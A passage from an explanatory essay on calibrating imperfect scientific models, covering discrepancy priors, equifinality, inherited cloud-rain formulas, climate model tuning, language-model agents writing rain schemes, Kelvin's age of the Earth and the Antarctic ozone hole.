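To estimate δ along with the parameters, Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as an unknown curve and give it a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. They use a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves. The user specifies roughly how far the curve strays from zero and how quickly it can bend. A version in Nuclear TALENT's *Framework*, from course material on nuclear theory, makes the ingredients visible. The covariance between the discrepancies at two points x and x′ is

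K(x, x′) = c² (x·x′)^r · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The parameter c sets the size of the discrepancy. The correlation length ℓ sets how far apart two points can be and still have related discrepancies, and r makes the discrepancy grow with x. An analyst who sets r = 0 assumes the model is equally unreliable everywhere.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan added a plain Gaussian process, centred on zero, to the simple machine. The range of plausible values for β became much wider and no longer closed in on the wrong value as data accumulated, but it still did not include 0.65. With β = 0.65, the discrepancy δ is never positive and reaches −0.43 at an effort of 4, whereas with β = 0.565 it varies between about +0.06 and −0.09. The data are consistent with both curves, but a prior centred on zero makes the second far more plausible. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional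 Computer Simulations* (2026), the prior on δ can still influence the parameter estimates however much data there is.

Prediction inside the range of the data does improve. With observations between 0 and 4, the combined estimate of simulator plus discrepancy at an effort of 1.5 is accurate and gets better with more data. The split between β and δ doesn't matter there, because the prediction depends only on the total. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, also find by mathematical analysis that the method is unreliable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the response. That may be enough for someone filling gaps in a flow record.

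Outside that range, the discrepancy term stops helping as the distance from the observations grows. In the formula above with r = 0, the correlation between two discrepancies is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ, 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ. Beyond that distance, the observations have almost no effect on the estimated discrepancy, which returns to its prior average of zero. The forecast is then just the calibrated simulator's output with a wide interval around it. In the simple machine, that interval still covered the truth at an effort of 6. The prediction got worse at larger efforts, and O'Hagan warns that such intervals may not be wide enough.

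Knowing the true parameter would not correct the forecast either. At an effort of 6 the machine does 3.0 units of work, but the model forecasts 3.39 with the biased β of 0.565 and 3.9 with the true β of 0.65. Because the model leaves out friction, the wrong parameter gives a better forecast than the right one. A good forecast at that effort needs both the true β and the right discrepancy of −0.9.

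### Where the prior knowledge comes from

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only after they added to the prior some knowledge of the machine that did not come from the observations. They required the discrepancy to have zero value and zero slope at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, because an idle machine loses nothing to friction and losses grow as it works harder.

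Someone who knows this much about friction should often add it to the model. But saying that losses start at zero and increase takes less knowledge than writing a formula for them, and a prior can use that weaker knowledge. Even that knowledge may be hard to get. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models* notes that it is often difficult to specify where a theory holds exactly, and proposes a covariance that needs only a judgement that the theory is more reliable in one region than in another. In the formula, r represents this judgement.

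Other statisticians have tried to settle the value of θ by defining it. Tuo and Wu define the "true" parameter as the one that minimises the mean squared difference between the simulator and reality over the range of conditions. This value exists and can be estimated from data. For the simple machine it is 0.605, 0.565 or 0.529 depending on the range of the experiment (bottom row of the first table), so it is not a property of the machine. Tuo and Wu argue that the user wants predictions, and this is a sound defence for predictions within the range.

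Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, aim to estimate the physical value instead. They split the discrepancy into a part that remains when the parameter is right and a part that comes from using the wrong parameter. The user then has to fix the average of the first part over some chosen region, using zero if no better value is known. In the simple machine, setting the average to zero over efforts from 0 to 4 gives β = 0.575. Setting it to zero only over efforts from 0 to 0.5, where friction hardly matters, gives 0.639. The second estimate is better, but choosing that region requires knowing where the model is nearly right.

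Li and Xiong applied a refined version to the mirrors in machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. It predicted the mirrors' behaviour at temperatures far above those in the calibration data much better than existing methods did. So an imperfect model can extrapolate when the constraint suits the problem, though they say existing calibration methods leave this challenge largely unsolved.

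### Equifinality

In models with many parameters, changing several at once can leave the output almost the same. Hydrologists call this equifinality, and Keith Beven, a British hydrologist, made it a central topic of the field in a series of papers from the early 1990s on. Beven concluded that searching for one best parameter set is a mistake. With Andrew Binley, he proposed keeping every set that reproduces the observations acceptably and making the forecast with all of them. He extended the point to model structures, since quite different models of a catchment may fit its flow about equally well.

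The one-store model has equifinality when the starting storage is unknown. A flow of 10 mm on day one fits a store of 100 mm with k = 0.1, 200 mm with k = 0.05, or 50 mm with k = 0.2.

Better data sometimes settle the matter. If day two is dry and 2 mm evaporates each day, the three sets predict 8.8, 9.4 and 7.6 mm, and a decent gauge can tell them apart. Data from a wider range of conditions can also expose a wrong structure. With 91 observations at each effort level, the simple machine gives β = 0.611 at low effort and 0.528 at high effort. The gap is nearly four times its standard deviation, so no single β can be right for both. With 11 observations at each level, the estimates are 0.549 and 0.533, too close to reveal the error.

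More of the same data is another matter. Years of flow under similar weather at the gauge below the dam would fix the calibrated k ever more precisely at the wrong value. What would help is a different kind of measurement. The calibrated model has 104 mm of water in the soil where the real soil has 82 mm, so soil moisture would distinguish them, and a gauge above the dam would do it at once. These measurements have troubles of their own, since a probe samples a few centimetres of soil and the model's store stands for the whole catchment. The objection therefore limits Beven's argument without defeating it. New data can shrink the set of acceptable models, but a modeller usually has the data that happen to exist, and for most rivers that means flow. (A later section covers history matching, which rules out parameter values instead of looking for the best one.)

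### Two models of the upper Mekong

Dang, Chowdhury and Galelli (2020), in *On the representation of water reservoir storage and operations*, ran the dam experiment on a real river with a full model. In VIC, the grid-cell model described earlier, they rewrote the component that carries runoff down the river network so that it could also simulate water entering and leaving reservoirs. They then calibrated VIC twice for the upper Mekong basin, once with reservoirs and once without, using the same kind of automatic search and daily river flow from 1996 to 2005.

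The two versions reproduced daily flow equally well, but the version without reservoirs used different soil parameters, which compensated for the missing dams. Deep, slowly draining soil can affect a river in much the same way as a dam that stores water in the wet season and releases it in the dry season. Without reservoirs, VIC therefore got the flow at the gauge right but represented surface runoff, infiltration and baseflow (the slow seepage that feeds a river between storms) poorly.

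Dang and colleagues then ran both versions with the same projected weather for 2050 to 2060, taken from five global climate models under two greenhouse gas emissions scenarios. In both scenarios, the two versions gave different minimum, maximum and average monthly flows. We would expect this if the model's soil is substituting for dams. Warmer air and different rain change how much water soil holds and loses to evaporation, while a reservoir's releases depend mainly on the people who operate it. There is therefore no reason to expect soil parameters that reproduce a reservoir's effect in one climate to do so in another.

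The comparison isolates the effect of including reservoirs, because both versions used the same model, observations and calibration method. The size of the error in either projection is unknown, since nobody has measured the Mekong in the 2050s. The version with reservoirs also has structural errors and depends on assumptions about how operators will run the dams decades from now, but it is still more credible because the dams exist.

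No score for daily flow would have shown a user which version to trust. The same is true when AI agents calibrate VIC at Bengbu, on a river that people have heavily altered. The Mekong researchers had a simpler source of evidence, a global database of reservoirs and dams that lists the structures one of their two models left out.

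## Inherited parameterisations

Dang and colleagues could look up the missing upper Mekong dams in a database, but no database lists the formulas in a model that suit its system badly. Many of these formulas are older than the model itself, and later users apply them to conditions other than those they were fitted to. The formula for turning cloud droplets into rain is a good example because it is short and its origin is documented.

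### A formula for drizzle

Cloud droplets are so small that they hardly fall. They become rain by colliding and merging, but a climate model can't track each droplet, so it stores the mass of cloud water, the mass of rainwater and often the number of droplets in each grid cell. It therefore needs a formula for how fast cloud water turns into rain. Modellers divide this process into autoconversion, in which droplets merge into the first drizzle drops, and accretion, in which those drops collect more droplets as they fall.

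Khairoutdinov and Kogan (2000), in *A new cloud physics parameterization in a large-eddy simulation model*, published a formula for each:

autoconversion = 1350 · q_c^2.47 · N_c^(−1.79)

accretion = 67 · (q_c · q_r)^1.15

Here q_c and q_r are the cloud water and rainwater in kilograms per kilogram of air, N_c is the number of droplets per cubic centimetre, and both rates are in kilograms per kilogram per second.

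Khairoutdinov and Kogan fitted their formulas to simulated marine stratocumulus, the low, flat layers of cloud that cover large areas of cool ocean. The simulation computed the air's motion on a fine grid and tracked the number of droplets of each size, and the formulas were fitted to the rates that followed from those droplet sizes. The formulas agreed well with the full simulation for one cloud layer without drizzle and one with heavy drizzle. In Khairoutdinov's dissertation, *Large-eddy simulation of stratocumulus-topped boundary layer*, the simulation also reproduced most of the features that aircraft had measured on two flights, one over the North Sea in 1982 and one in 1992. But the exponents 2.47 and −1.79 come from regression, and no theory of droplet collisions requires them.

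In a cloud with 0.5 g of water per kilogram of air and 50 droplets per cubic centimetre, which is typical of clean air over the sea, the autoconversion rate is 1350 × 0.0005^2.47 × 50^(−1.79) = 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ per second. That is 0.031 g/kg per hour, or 6% of the cloud's water. With the same water spread over 200 droplets per cubic centimetre, as in more polluted air, the rate is 0.0026 g/kg per hour, a twelfth as much, because the smaller droplets collide less often.

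### The same formula in other clouds

The formula returns a plausible rate for any cloud, including a tall storm cloud over land. To test how well its constants apply to other clouds, Lamb (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, compared it with McSnow, a detailed simulation that follows representative droplets as they collide and needs far too much computation to run inside a climate model. Lamb kept the form of the two equations and refitted their constants to 719 McSnow runs. Each run started from a cloud with 0.2 to 2 g of water per cubic metre and a mean droplet radius of 9 to 15 micrometres.

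| Number in the formula | Published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| Autoconversion multiplier | 1350 | 2919 |
| Exponent of cloud water | 2.47 | 2.694 |
| Exponent of droplet number | −1.79 | −3.219 |
| Accretion multiplier | 67 | 801 |
| Accretion exponent | 1.15 | 1.206 |

For the example cloud with 50 droplets per cubic centimetre, the retuned autoconversion rate is about 1/680 of the published one. Once the cloud contains 0.05 g/kg of rain, however, the retuned accretion rate is 4.5 times the published one. On 100 clouds that Lamb had kept out of the fitting, retuning reduced the error score from 6.02 to 0.63. The published version had the worst score of the four well-known schemes in the comparison. These results show how badly its numbers can fit other clouds, though they may still be right for marine stratocumulus.

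The error that remains after retuning is mostly structural. On the same test, the error fell from 1.46 to 0.27 for the scheme of Seifert and Beheng (2001), which corrects for how far the conversion to rain has gone. Khairoutdinov and Kogan's equations still have more than twice that error, even with the best parameter values Lamb could find.

The size of the grid cell matters too. Global models have cells 25 to 300 km wide, which uniform cloud rarely fills. Suppose half of a cell holds 1 g/kg of cloud water and the other half none, with the same droplet number in the cloudy half as before. The cloudy half then has twice the cell's average of 0.5 g/kg, so its rate is 2^2.47 = 5.5 times what the formula gives for the average. The other half contributes nothing, so the true average rate is 2.8 times the formula's value. A modeller can compensate by raising the multiplier, but the right correction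 depends on how patchy the cloud is.

Even the line between cloud and rain is a convention. Belochitski and Kogan, who co-wrote the original formula, point out in *Parameterization of cloud physics processes in marine stratocumulus* (2007) that measurements and simulations generally show no gap between the two, and that the computed rates are quite sensitive to where a modeller draws the line. A model with a different dividing line therefore needs different parameter values.

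### Tuning inside one model

According to Lamb, atmospheric models still regularly use all four schemes. Model developers usually adjust the parameters. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2014 poll of 23 climate modelling centres, in which all but one did so to give the model desired properties. The formulas for cloud droplets and rain were frequently adjusted by 65% of the centres, a higher share than for any other part. The most common decisive target, named by 70% of the centres, was the balance between the energy Earth receives and the energy it loses.

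Developers can easily correct a model's energy balance by adjusting its clouds. A change of 1 watt per square metre in that balance typically shifts the model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but that figure is uncertain by several watts. A developer can therefore correct a model that is 1 °C too warm by increasing the clouds' cooling by about 5%, which no observation would contradict. The adjustment works whatever caused the imbalance, so a cloud parameter can end up compensating for a fault in the ocean or the sea ice.

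One such parameter is the droplet size at which rain begins to form. Aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, make cloud droplets smaller and more numerous, so clouds reflect more sunlight and are slower to produce rain. In CM3, a climate model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, this effect cooled the climate so strongly that the model produced too little warming over the twentieth century. Hourdin and colleagues describe how lowering the size threshold gave more realistic warming, but only at values smaller than observations support.

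Golaz, Horowitz and Levy, in *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*, had built two alternative versions of CM3 with different cloud parameters and the same energy balance. Golaz et al. found that the present-day climate of all the versions was nearly indistinguishable, but that the cooling that aerosols cause by changing clouds differed by as much as 1.2 watts per square metre. A rule of thumb gives a sense of the size. Hourdin and colleagues approximate the warming under a gradually increasing forcing as

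ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ)

where F is the forcing, κ measures how fast the deep ocean takes up heat, and λ measures how the climate's feedbacks respond to warming. In climate models the denominator averages about 2 watts per square metre per degree, so a difference of 1.2 watts is worth about 0.6 °C. The observed warming was about 1 °C. This is equifinality again, in a case where the future depends on which of the matching versions is right.

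The tuned threshold depends on everything else in CM3, though someone who reuses it may take it for a fact about droplets. Records of such choices are sparse. The fifth round of CMIP, the international project that compares climate models, did not ask modelling groups to document their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that many modellers see tuning as tinkering not worth publishing in a journal, and that some fear disclosing it will help people who dispute climate projections.

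Tuning can also reveal a bad formula. If a model matches observations only with a parameter value outside the plausible range, or needs different values in different regions, developers have reason to reconsider the equation. To use this evidence, they need to know the plausible range and take a violation of it seriously even when the overall fit is good. Suzuki, Golaz and colleagues (2014) used this kind of evidence in *Evaluating cloud parameterizations in a climate model with satellite observations*, testing uncertain rain parameters against satellite observations instead of the global energy balance.

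### Numbers fixed in the source code

A user can adjust a parameter only if the software exposes it, usually in a settings file or a table. Programmers write many other numbers directly into the code, and calibration never changes them.

The one-store model has such a number in its outflow formula, Q = kS, which is the same as Q = kS¹ with the exponent fixed at 1. The first section described a catchment that releases 10 mm a day from a store of 100 mm and 2.5 mm a day from a store of 50 mm. No single k in Q = kS can match both, but an exponent of 2 with k = 0.001 matches them exactly. If users can set the exponent, the misfit is a parameter error that calibration can repair, but if the exponent is fixed in the code, it is a structural error for anyone who doesn't edit the program.

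Mendoza, Clark and colleagues, in *Are we unnecessarily constraining the agility of complex process-based models?*, argue that hard-coded numbers are one reason why elaborate models often do no better than simple ones. They examined Noah-MP, a widely used land-surface model, in three headwater catchments of the Colorado River basin. Kollipara (2015), summarising the results in *Inflexibility of some hydrological models limits accuracy*, reports that simulated runoff was inaccurate with the default hard-coded numbers, and that changing those numbers affected accuracy more than anything else. The numbers included the rate at which runoff declines and the largest share of the ground that can be saturated, both of which vary from place to place.

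In *The impact of standard and hard-coded parameters on the hydrologic fluxes*, Cuntz and colleagues (2016) found 139 hard-coded parameters in Noah-MP's code, almost twice as many as the 71 in its input tables. They varied the parameters that applied to their set-up in 12 American catchments, and the most influential one was hard-coded in the formula for how strongly the soil surface resists evaporation.

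Three catchments is a small sample, and both studies used only Noah-MP, but the mechanism isn't specific to that model. A person or an AI agent who calibrates only the exposed parameters will push them to values that compensate for errors in the hidden ones, and the result will look like a normal calibration.

### Copied code and familiar models

Formulas also travel when one group builds its model from another's code. Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 climate models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. They concentrated on the atmosphere, including its parameterisations, and sorted the models into 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar climate properties. (That makes agreement among them weaker evidence than it seems, which a later section takes up.)

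In an earlier manuscript with the same title, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) explain that they had to reconstruct the family tree from publications, model descriptions and the centres' websites, because few models have public source code. A group typically copies an existing model, renames it and develops it separately, so users may assume that the two are independent. Kuma and colleagues expect models with open code or wide licences to have the most descendants, whether or not they are the best. Some copying surely reflects quality, since groups have good reason to start from a model they trust, but a family tree doesn't show whether a group chose a model for its quality or its availability.

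Users who write no code also inherit formulas, through the model they pick. Addor and Melsen (2018), in *Legacy, rather than adequacy, drives the selection of hydrological models*, found 1,529 papers from 1991 to 2018 whose abstracts mention one of seven river flow models. At the 50 institutes with at least five of these papers, the institute's favourite model appeared in 74% of its papers on average, compared with about 14% if institutes had no preference. The Swedish weather service used HBV, a model popular across Scandinavia, in 94% of its papers, and the University of Washington used VIC in 92%.

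Addor and Melsen then compared keywords for landscape, scale and purpose to see whether researchers matched models to tasks, and found few clear patterns. Five of the seven models had been used in both tropical and alpine regions. Their evidence for habit is strong, but the 14% baseline is easy to beat. An institute that always studies snowy catchments might rightly use the same snow model every time, and the abstracts give only a rough idea of what each study needed.

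Habit also has benefits. Someone who has used a model for years can set it up quickly, spot a suspicious result and find its cause. The first two sections showed how much operational error an unfamiliar model can lead to. But long use also makes a model's assumptions hard to see. Addor and Melsen cite a survey of 45 model users by Fleming (2009). The most common reason for choosing a model, given by 28%, was that it captured all the necessary processes, but Fleming did not ask how they knew this.

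### Why a better part can make a model worse

Once a formula is in a model, developers adjust other parts around it. The two halves of the rain formula show the effect in miniature. Take the example cloud again, with 0.5 g/kg of water, 50 droplets per cubic centimetre and no rain. The table gives the time until a tenth of its water has become rain, for every combination of the published and retuned formulas. (The calculation holds the cloud water constant over that time, which is a small simplification.)

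| Autoconversion | Accretion | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Published | 21 |
| Retuned | Published | 110 |
| Published | Retuned | 8 |
| Retuned | Retuned | 41 |

If the retuned pair is right, the published pair produces rain 20 minutes early. Replacing only autoconversion makes the rain more than an hour late, and replacing only accretion makes it about half an hour early. Either change alone increases the error because the published autoconversion is too fast, which compensates for accretion that is too slow. A developer who judged each change by the timing of the rain would reject both and keep the published pair.

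The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that scientists cannot work out how much each part of a climate model contributes to the model's successes and failures. O'Loughlin (2023) sets out their reasoning in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*. The parts exchange results as the model runs, so nobody can add up their separate contributions to the final output. Developers also build and test each new part on top of the existing ones, adding kludges, which are inelegant fixes that improve the model as it stands at that moment. Later parts come to depend on the earlier ones, kludges included, which makes the earlier ones hard to change. Lenhard and Winsberg call this generative entrenchment, a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

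O'Loughlin considers that conclusion too strong. Lenhard and Winsberg grant that modellers had tracked down some errors. Their examples of failure come from comparisons of many models, where the difficulty may be that no one knows all the models well. And if they would reject every diagnosis because another part of the model might also be responsible, no evidence could count against their view. O'Loughlin gives the counterexample of a team at NCAR that traced excessive warming in its model to the cloud scheme after nearly 300 runs.

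O'Loughlin makes the stronger case, which is that diagnosis is possible. But 300 runs of a climate model take a lot of computing, and entrenchment explains why few groups do them for every part. Hourdin and colleagues, who build such models, report that in practice a new parameterisation often lowers a model's score even when its physics is better, because the old version had been tuned to hide other errors. The more heavily a group has tuned the old version, the harder it is to show that the new one is an improvement. Weather forecasting centres have known this for decades. Hourdin and colleagues propose giving more weight to measures of the process itself, such as how rain in the model depends on droplet size, and less to the overall match with the climate. For rain, this would mean comparing autoconversion and accretion separately with McSnow.

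### Ten language models write rain schemes

AI agents might shorten the years of expert work that replacing an inherited formula can take. Lamb tested this with ten language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the easiest task, each model had to turn the original publication of a rain scheme into working code in one attempt, without human help. The models made 100 attempts at each of the four schemes. Lamb's automatic tests required the code to run, conserve mass, stay stable over six simulated hours, and be differentiable, which makes it easier to tune. Lamb calls these requirements structural, but code can meet all of them and still have a large structural error.

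For Khairoutdinov and Kogan's scheme, 94 of 100 attempts passed. The other schemes scored 99, 85 and 74, and the 74 is partly because Lamb had not supplied the paper that contains that scheme's rate equations. Copying an inherited formula into new software thus now takes little time or effort, and it also copies the formula's constants, such as the 1350 and 2.47 in Khairoutdinov and Kogan's.

In the harder task, the models had to invent a scheme from a small sample of McSnow results, a list of the available variables and the physical requirements. In one version of the experiment, each model then revised its scheme over four rounds, with automatic feedback on the scheme's errors in the training simulations. Each model produced ten schemes this way, 100 in all, and Lamb scored them on the 100 clouds kept out of the search.

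Nineteen of the 100 schemes had a lower error in rain mass than the published Seifert and Beheng scheme, the most accurate of the inherited ones. Seven of the 19 came from Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. Only two, both from Opus 5.5, beat Lamb's retuned version of the Seifert and Beheng scheme. Feedback lowered the median error for eight of the ten language models, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one. For half of the models, the best of four independent attempts was at least as good as the typical revised scheme. Longer searches of twelve rounds did better for both models that Lamb tried them on.

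The best scheme is a modification of Seifert and Beheng's equations.

| Measure of error | Seifert and Beheng, published | Seifert and Beheng, retuned | Best scheme by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain mass, relative error | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Time until a tenth of the cloud is rain (minutes) | 7.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Rain mass, average percentage error | 191 | 47 | 48 |

Opus 5.5 kept the way autoconversion depends on cloud water and droplet mass, but changed the corrections for existing rain and the accounting of droplet numbers. The gain over the retuned scheme is small, and there is none on the last measure. The agent's scheme is also the best of 100 by score on the test clouds, so its score is partly luck, and the figures don't correct for this.

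Someone with an inherited formula may gain a lot from retuning it. Retuning removed most of the error of all four old schemes, and the expert-guided neural networks often lost their advantage once Lamb had retuned those schemes. It needs no new physics, only a trustworthy reference for the conditions of interest. Reducing the error further required changing the equations, which the agents did with modest success. All the unattended experiments cost about $117 at list prices, so a group could afford to search far more widely. Lamb leaves open whether agents can find better physics or mainly recombine existing ideas.

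Lamb's 819 starting conditions form a regular grid of water content, droplet size and spread of sizes. The agents had not seen the 100 test cases, but these came from the same grid as the rest, so the experiment measures how well a scheme interpolates within a known range. Khairoutdinov and Kogan's formula also did well on clouds like those used to derive it, and problems arose when others applied it to different clouds.

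McSnow is itself a model, used in place of observations because researchers can't yet observe droplets colliding over time inside a real cloud. It takes the probability that two colliding droplets merge from a table published in 1980, with changes from 1994. If that table is wrong, every retuned or newly invented scheme inherits the error, and the schemes' scores on the test clouds would not reveal it.

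Lamb also tested each scheme in a closed box, where droplets collide and nothing else happens. In a full model, rain removes water from the cloud, evaporates below it and changes the air's motion, which changes the cloud. Lamb warns that these interactions may amplify small errors or reverse the ranking of the schemes. The host model's developers will have tuned its clouds around the old formula, so a better one may disturb the model's energy balance and shift global temperature by a degree. They would then have to retune the model before they could tell whether the new formula had improved it.

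## Missing processes

A missing process is harder to spot than a poor rain formula, because the code contains no formula to compare with a better one and no parameter whose value could look suspicious. Careful calculations that lacked a process gave two famous wrong answers, one about the age of the Earth and the other about the future of the ozone layer. Adding a process can also introduce errors, as a current dispute over Antarctic ice shows.

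### Which omissions a modeller can list

Modellers leave some processes out on purpose, because they expect the effect to be small or lack the data. VIC carries no canal water between basins, and one of the two upper Mekong versions had no reservoirs. (A later section describes an AI agent that left a term out of a reactor model.)

Other processes are well known, but nobody can yet compute them at the model's scale. Ocean waves, for example, help crack the floating edges of the Antarctic ice sheet. *How Do Ice Shelves Calve?* (2026) simulates this cracking in detail and notes that current projections of sea-level rise do not explicitly represent it. Modellers either parameterise such a process, as they do clouds, or leave it out, which sets its effect to zero.

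There are also processes that nobody has thought of, or that nobody has connected with the system in question.

Before the first run, a modeller can list the processes left out deliberately and those that cannot be computed, and can often estimate how much they matter. For processes the modeller does not suspect, the list can include only a general warning that something may be missing. A modeller can also write an assumption down and still trust it too much, as Lord Kelvin did.

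### Kelvin's age of the Earth

In 1863 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Earth had been cooling. He assumed that it had solidified at a uniform high temperature T₀, that its surface had stayed cold ever since, and that heat travelled through the rock only by conduction. Conduction follows the equation

∂T/∂t = κ · ∂²T/∂z²

where T is temperature, t is time, z is depth and κ is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. With the surface at 0 °C, the solution is T = T₀ · erf(z / 2√(κt)). The error function, erf, rises from 0 at the surface towards 1 at great depth, and its slope at the surface is 2/√π. The temperature gradient at the surface is therefore

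G = T₀ / √(πκt), which gives t = T₀² / (πκG²)

The gradient gets shallower as the Earth ages, so measuring it in mines and boreholes gives the age. England, Molnar and Richter list Kelvin's inputs in GSA Today's *John Perry’s Neglected Critique of Kelvin’s Age for the Earth* (2007). He used about 3,900 °C for T₀, from experiments on melting rock, 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s for κ, and a gradient of one degree Fahrenheit per 50 feet, or 36.5 °C per kilometre. Then

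t = 3,900² / (π × 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0365²) = 3.03 × 10¹⁵ seconds

or 96 million years. Kelvin allowed for uncertainty in the gradient and the conductivity of rock, and put the age between 24 and 400 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, eleven times his upper limit.

Kelvin's arithmetic was right, and better inputs don't fix his estimate of the Earth's age, since his formula with modern values gives 24 to 96 million years. He had also calculated that the Sun, if powered by gravity, could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. The agreement between the two estimates strengthened his confidence, but both were wrong because each calculation left out a different process.

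### John Perry's correction

For an Earth 4.5 billion years old, Kelvin's formula predicts a temperature gradient of only 5.3 °C per kilometre, a seventh of the measured one, so something the formula leaves out must have kept the gradient steep. Kelvin treated the Earth as solid, and in a solid Earth only about the outer 100 km cools in 100 million years. That is roughly 5% of the volume of the mantle, the rock between the crust and the core, and the heat below stays where it is.

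John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, published the answer in 1895. If the deep interior is even partly fluid, hot material rises and cold material sinks, and this convection carries heat upwards far faster than conduction does. Nobody could compute convection in the mantle before there were computers, so Perry replaced it with a simple stand-in, a perfectly mixed interior under a thin solid lid. The heat that crosses the lid must equal the heat that the interior loses:

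(K·Tᵢ/L) · 4πR² = −(4/3)πR³ · ρc · dTᵢ/dt

Here Tᵢ is the temperature of the interior, L is the thickness of the lid, R is the Earth's radius, K is the conductivity of rock and ρc is the heat stored per cubic metre per degree. The solution is Tᵢ = T₀ · exp(−3κt/RL), where T₀ is the starting temperature and κ = K/ρc. With a 50 km lid, a radius of 6,400 km and κ = 10⁻⁶ m²/s, the interior takes 3.4 billion years to cool to 37% of its starting temperature.

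The table gives the calculated heat flow out of the ground at different ages, in milliwatts per square metre, using modern values for the other inputs (T₀ = 1,300 °C and K = 3 watts per metre per degree). The measured value is between 40 and 80.

| Age (billion years) | Solid Earth | Solid Earth with radioactive heat | Lid over mixed interior | Lid over mixed interior with radioactive heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
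| 0.1 | 39 | 40 | 76 | 77 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 58 | 69 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 | 43 | 62 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 52 |

Perry's lid alone allows an age of a little over 2 billion years, enough to reconcile the physics with the age geologists needed.

Including radioactive heat would hardly have changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, as England, Molnar and Richter show in GSA Today, though many people believe it was the process he missed. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed in 1903 that radioactive decay releases heat, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford argued the next year that this heat undid Kelvin's limit. Radioactive elements in the Earth produce about half as much heat as the planet loses, but they are spread through the whole mantle, and in a solid Earth, heat from deep rock can't reach the surface in time. If each cubic metre produces heat at a rate A, the heat flow at the surface rises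 by only 2A√(κt/π) after time t, where κ is the rock's thermal diffusivity. After 100 million years, the rise is 1.3 milliwatts per square metre.

Radioactivity does matter in a mixed interior, because mixing brings the deep heat to the lid. Adding the same heating to Perry's equation (last column) gives a result within the measured range at 4.5 billion years, though the figures are rough because the heating was stronger in the past. Convection was therefore the most important omission, since without it the radioactive heat stays buried.

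Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age explicitly assumed that the Earth was rigid, which ruled out convection, and that it was uniform and had no undiscovered source of energy. He had evidence for rigidity, since the tides showed that at least the outer 1,500 km of the mantle was as stiff as steel. But tides show only how rock behaves over hours, and Kelvin needed to know how it behaved over hundreds of millions of years. Perry pointed to "the gradual closing up of passages in a mine" as evidence that rock flows slowly. He also reminded Kelvin of cobbler's wax, which looks solid but lets a bullet sink through it within a year, as Kelvin's own demonstrations had shown. Kelvin missed the point, but full calculations of mantle convection have since confirmed Perry's reasoning, as England and colleagues note in their American Scientist article (2007). Perry's crude approximation of convection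 gave a far better estimate of the Earth's age than leaving convection out.

Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age left out nuclear fusion, which nobody at the time could have named. His assumption about undiscovered energy covered fusion in principle, but he could not use it to judge how wrong his estimate might be.

### Ozone over Antarctica

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, absorbs ultraviolet light. By the 1980s scientists knew that chlorine from industrial gases could destroy ozone, and they used models to project how much would be lost. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) describes recent assessments that used one-dimensional models, which compute a single column of air, in this case at 30° N, the latitude of Cairo. These assessments suggested that total ozone would change little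 for at least another decade. The paper notes that people often accepted such results "by default" as estimates for the whole globe.

But by 1984, their instruments at Halley, a British research station in Antarctica, were recording a springtime ozone layer only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, from the British research funding agency UKRI. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, put the loss at about 30%. The loss had grown smoothly since about 1975 and occurred only in spring.

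The standard models lacked reactions that take place on the surfaces of cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which don't attack ozone and hardly react with each other as gases. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and the two compounds can react on the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

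When the Sun returns in spring, its light splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which can destroy ozone. In one cycle that chemists proposed in 1986, bromine helps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

Br + O₃ → BrO + O₂

ClO + BrO → Cl + Br + O₂

Two molecules of ozone have become three of ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine and bromine atoms are free to start again. (Chemists soon identified a similar cycle without bromine that destroys more of the ozone.)

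Solomon and colleagues calculated that the reaction on cloud particles produces ozone losses like those observed. Their results also agreed with measurements of nitric acid (HNO₃) and nitrogen dioxide over Antarctica, which is better evidence than a match with ozone alone, since they had set out to explain the ozone loss. Bowman (1986) offered a rival explanation, arguing from satellite data that variations in stratospheric circulation had contributed to the decline, and noted that ozone had also fallen in the northern spring. In 1987 research aircraft found high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) where ozone was low, which settled the main question in favour of chemistry.

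The model represented the atmosphere as a single column at 30° N, a deliberate simplification that was reasonable for a first global estimate. It also lacked reactions that need polar cold, so comparing the column with even excellent data from 30° N would not have revealed the omission.

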